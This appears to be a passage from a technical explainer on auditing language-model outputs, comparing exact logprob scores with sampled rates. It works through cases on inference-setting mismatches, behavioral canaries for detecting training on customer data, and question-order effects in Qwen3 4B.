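| Grader error | Sampled rate too high with false positives, too low with missed hits | Have people regrade some flagged and some unflagged replies |
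| Numerical mismatch | Exact value too high or too low | Compare the sampler's saved logprobs with the rescored ones, token by token |
| Too few samples | Sampled rate too high or too low; often zero for a rare event | Draw more samples and change nothing else |

Whether the exact value is higher or lower than the sampled rate helps rule out causes. With 8 "no" answers, the exact value is higher, so omitted wordings can't explain the gap. Adding them would only raise the exact value and widen the gap.

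### Changing one factor at a time

Two errors can cancel. If the server ran the small model at temperature 2, the event would have a probability of 0.258. If the grader also caught only 35% of the "no" answers, the sampled rate would be 0.09, which matches the exact value at temperature 1. Correcting only the grader would raise the sampled rate to about 0.258, and the auditor might wrongly blame the new grader for the disagreement.

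Karvonen and colleagues produced such a cancellation deliberately by changing the temperature of quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B until their average $-\ln p$ matched the correct model's. Detectors based on this average then did little better than guessing, but the seed-based score still worked. Agreement on one number is therefore weak evidence that two systems have the same settings.

Their main experiments avoid the problem by changing exactly one setting from the reference in each faulty configuration, such as using a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. When they compared vLLM with the Hugging Face library, they reproduced vLLM's sampling procedure in Hugging Face, so any difference in the results had to come from the forward pass. For one mixture-of-experts model, switching libraries caused a gap about as large as storing the model's intermediate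 results in 8 bits, so an auditor who had made both changes at once couldn't have told which one mattered.

A live service can have several faults at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's replies. InfoQ (2025) reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, another corrupted the output of three models, and the third, a compiler error, disturbed top-k selection in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so users' complaints did not indicate any single cause.

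To separate such faults, an auditor can start from a setup in which the two measurements agree, for example by running both in the same library with one request at a time. The auditor then restores the differences from the original setup one by one, repeating the comparison after each. The last comparison should use the full original setup, because testing each change alone will miss a gap that appears only when two changes are combined.

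### Scoring a phrase that would take too long to count

Some audits use exact scoring because the effect is too small to detect by counting samples. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz asked in *Behavioral Canaries* (April 2026) whether an outsider can detect that a company has trained a model on customers' documents after promising not to. The auditor puts a marker in some documents and gives better ratings to answers that contain an unusual phrase, such as a string of random capital letters. If the company uses both the documents and the ratings for reinforcement learning, the marker may later make the phrase slightly more likely.

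To measure this, the researchers scored the phrase $m$ after a fixed opening $a$ of the answer, once with the marker in the document $d$ and once without it:

$$s = \text{average of } \bigl[\ln p(m \mid d_{\text{marker}}, q, a) - \ln p(m \mid d, q, a)\bigr]$$

Here $q$ is the question, and the average covers many documents held out of training. They trained 100 small models on a question-answering task, half of them with the documents. The models that broke the rule had an average $s$ of about 0.08, so the marker raised the geometric mean probability of the phrase by about 8%.

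Such a small change is hard to detect by sampling. If the phrase had a probability of 0.001 without the marker, it would take about 1.2 million replies with the marker, and as many without it, for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Scoring takes two forward passes per document. Chen and colleagues say that an auditor without logprobs could sample instead, but that this would cost more and be less likely to detect the effect.

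At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the compliant models, the audit caught 67% of the noncompliant ones (90% interval, 33% to 77%). The results were similar on a meeting-summary task. A flag is weaker evidence if violations are rare. If one company in 20 broke the rule, about 26% of the flagged companies would have broken it.

The score compares the same phrase at the same position with and without the marker, so it supports a claim about training. It doesn't measure how often the model would write the phrase on its own. When the model generates freely, it may never write the fixed opening, and it may write the phrase somewhere else.

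The average logprob difference can be positive even when the phrase becomes rarer overall. Suppose the phrase's probability rises from 1 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ in one document and falls from 0.010 to 0.009 in another. The two logprob differences average +0.08, but across both documents the model writes the phrase about 10% less often.

Limited access to logprobs is another obstacle. The researchers point out that OpenAI and Google offer them through their APIs, but a list of the 20 most likely tokens will often leave out the tokens of a random string. The researchers tested only models they had trained themselves, so their experiments do not show that the audit would work through such an API.

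### Tracking the probability outside two answers

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, July 2026) tested whether Qwen3 4B follows a pattern found in human surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Yet the share who gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same in either order, at 22.1% and 22.5%. The audit used 18 pairs of questions, read the model's answers from the first token, and measured how much probability this left out.

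Kang computed the probability of both possible answers to the opening question, added each one to the conversation in turn, and computed the probabilities of the answers to the next question. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of each pair of answers. This works even when the model almost never gives the opening answer, so that sampling would rarely produce it.

Kang measured the probability of "yes", renormalized over "yes" and "no". For many questions, the letters "A" and "B" stood for the two answers. At every position, Kang also recorded the total probability of all other tokens and required it to stay below 1%. The largest value was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The final results included a worst-case range, calculated by assigning this leftover probability to the two answers in whatever way changed the result most. The range was too narrow to matter because the leftover probability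 was so small.

Kang also compared the scores with answers sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off. In all six checks, each using 200 pairs of answers, the sampled rates agreed with the exact values within Clopper-Pearson intervals. These checks would reveal a serious fault but not a small one. A pair that never appears in 200 samples could still have a probability of up to 1.8%, the upper limit of the 95% interval.

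The software had produced these samples in batches of 64. Kang later found that, on a newer version of the software, generating in larger batches distorted the output, while generating one sequence at a time matched the forward pass. Repeating the six checks with a batch size of one changed none of the conclusions. This repeat was needed to rule out coincidence as the explanation for the original agreement.

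The exact values passed every check but were still a poor substitute for a survey. For 17 of the 18 question pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the measured positions. Asking it to answer as an average American of a given year did not change this for 7 of 8 pairs. Swapping the letters "A" and "B" changed the conclusion about whether the regularity held for 4 of the 13 pairs that used letters.

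The scores therefore accurately describe which label Qwen3 4B gives under these prompts, and the tiny leftover probability shows that it almost never gives anything else. But both measurements used a prompt that allowed only a single letter or word, with no explanation, and the sampling check kept only replies with the allowed labels, so neither shows how often the model would say yes in its own words. Kang acknowledges that the measured quantity differs from ordinary generation.
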